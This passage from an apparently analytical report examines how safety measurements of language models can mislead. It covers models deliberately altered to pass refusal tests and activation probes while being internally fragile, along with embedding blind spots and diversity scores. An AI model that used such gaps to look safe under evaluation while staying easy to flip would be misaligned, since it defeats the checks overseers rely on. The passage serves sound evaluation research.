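A model's behavior can also be a misleading measure of its robustness. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three small open models so that they behaved as safely as before under ordinary tests but became more fragile internally. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. Jailbreak tests did not consistently reveal the fragility, since one altered model was easier to jailbreak than its original and another was harder.

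Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on the original models' activations to distinguish refusals from harmful answers. It worked almost perfectly on both the original and altered models, and its scores barely differed between them. Only tests that intervened on the models, instead of just observing them, revealed the difference.

The probe failed because it identifies whether a response is a refusal, and the altered models did refuse. It doesn't measure whether a small change would turn that refusal into a harmful answer. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a better safety measure than one based on its behavior, because the measurement also has to capture the property of interest.

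The same limitation applies to B, the share of failures that safety training removes. Two datasets could give the same B on a set of test prompts but leave the model with different margins of safety. Hsiung and colleagues' 7B models may be a mild, unplanned example. With 5,000 safety examples, they produced unsafe replies 7.0 and 6.7 percent of the time before fine-tuning on Alpaca, and 44.7 and 39.7 percent of the time after it. The gap after fine-tuning could be partly noise.

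Jiang and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They built the models to have this weakness and don't claim that ordinary safety training produces it. The result shows that a model can behave well without being internally robust, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Sorting the disagreements by cause

Some disagreements arise because a space can't represent a distinction that affects the outcome. The embeddings of DiverseReason and DiversePersona barely reflected the difference in reasoning. An embedding of prompts doesn't change when someone rewrites the responses as lists. Such blind spots make e large in the two-model bound. A developer can look for a blind spot by changing only the suspected feature and checking whether the vectors change.

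Other disagreements arise because a space represents distinctions that don't matter to the target. The stories in math problems are the clearest example, and surface edits to prompt injections may be another. These distinctions inflate a diversity score and can lead a developer to pay for redundant examples. The developer has to test the target to learn whether a distinction is irrelevant, because the vectors don't show this. The result can also vary by task. For example, personas might matter to a different degree in math problems than in harmful requests.

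A measure can also capture something other than what the developer wants to know. Similarity to later training data is relevant to how long safety training lasts, while distance to harmful requests is relevant to which requests it reaches. Counting techniques gives rare ones the same weight as common ones, but a Vendi score mostly reflects the common ones. Refusal rates describe a model's current behavior, and tests that intervene on the model show how easily that behavior could change. In these cases both measures can be correct, and a better representation space would not make them agree.

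Two of these causes apply to the trick questions. A measure of topic doesn't represent the kind of misleading wording that trick questions share with disguised requests. Even a space that represented this wording perfectly could leave the coverage radius unchanged, because the radius measures the distance to the nearest example, not whether training has made the model less sensitive to a direction.

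The comparison in He et al. is harder to classify because it changed the scoring rule along with the space. Applying both rules in both spaces would separate the two effects. If gradients still ranked GSM8K correctly and representations still ranked it backwards under the same rule, the space would be the likely cause. If the subtraction also corrected the ranking by representation, the original disagreement would mostly reflect the choice of reference examples.
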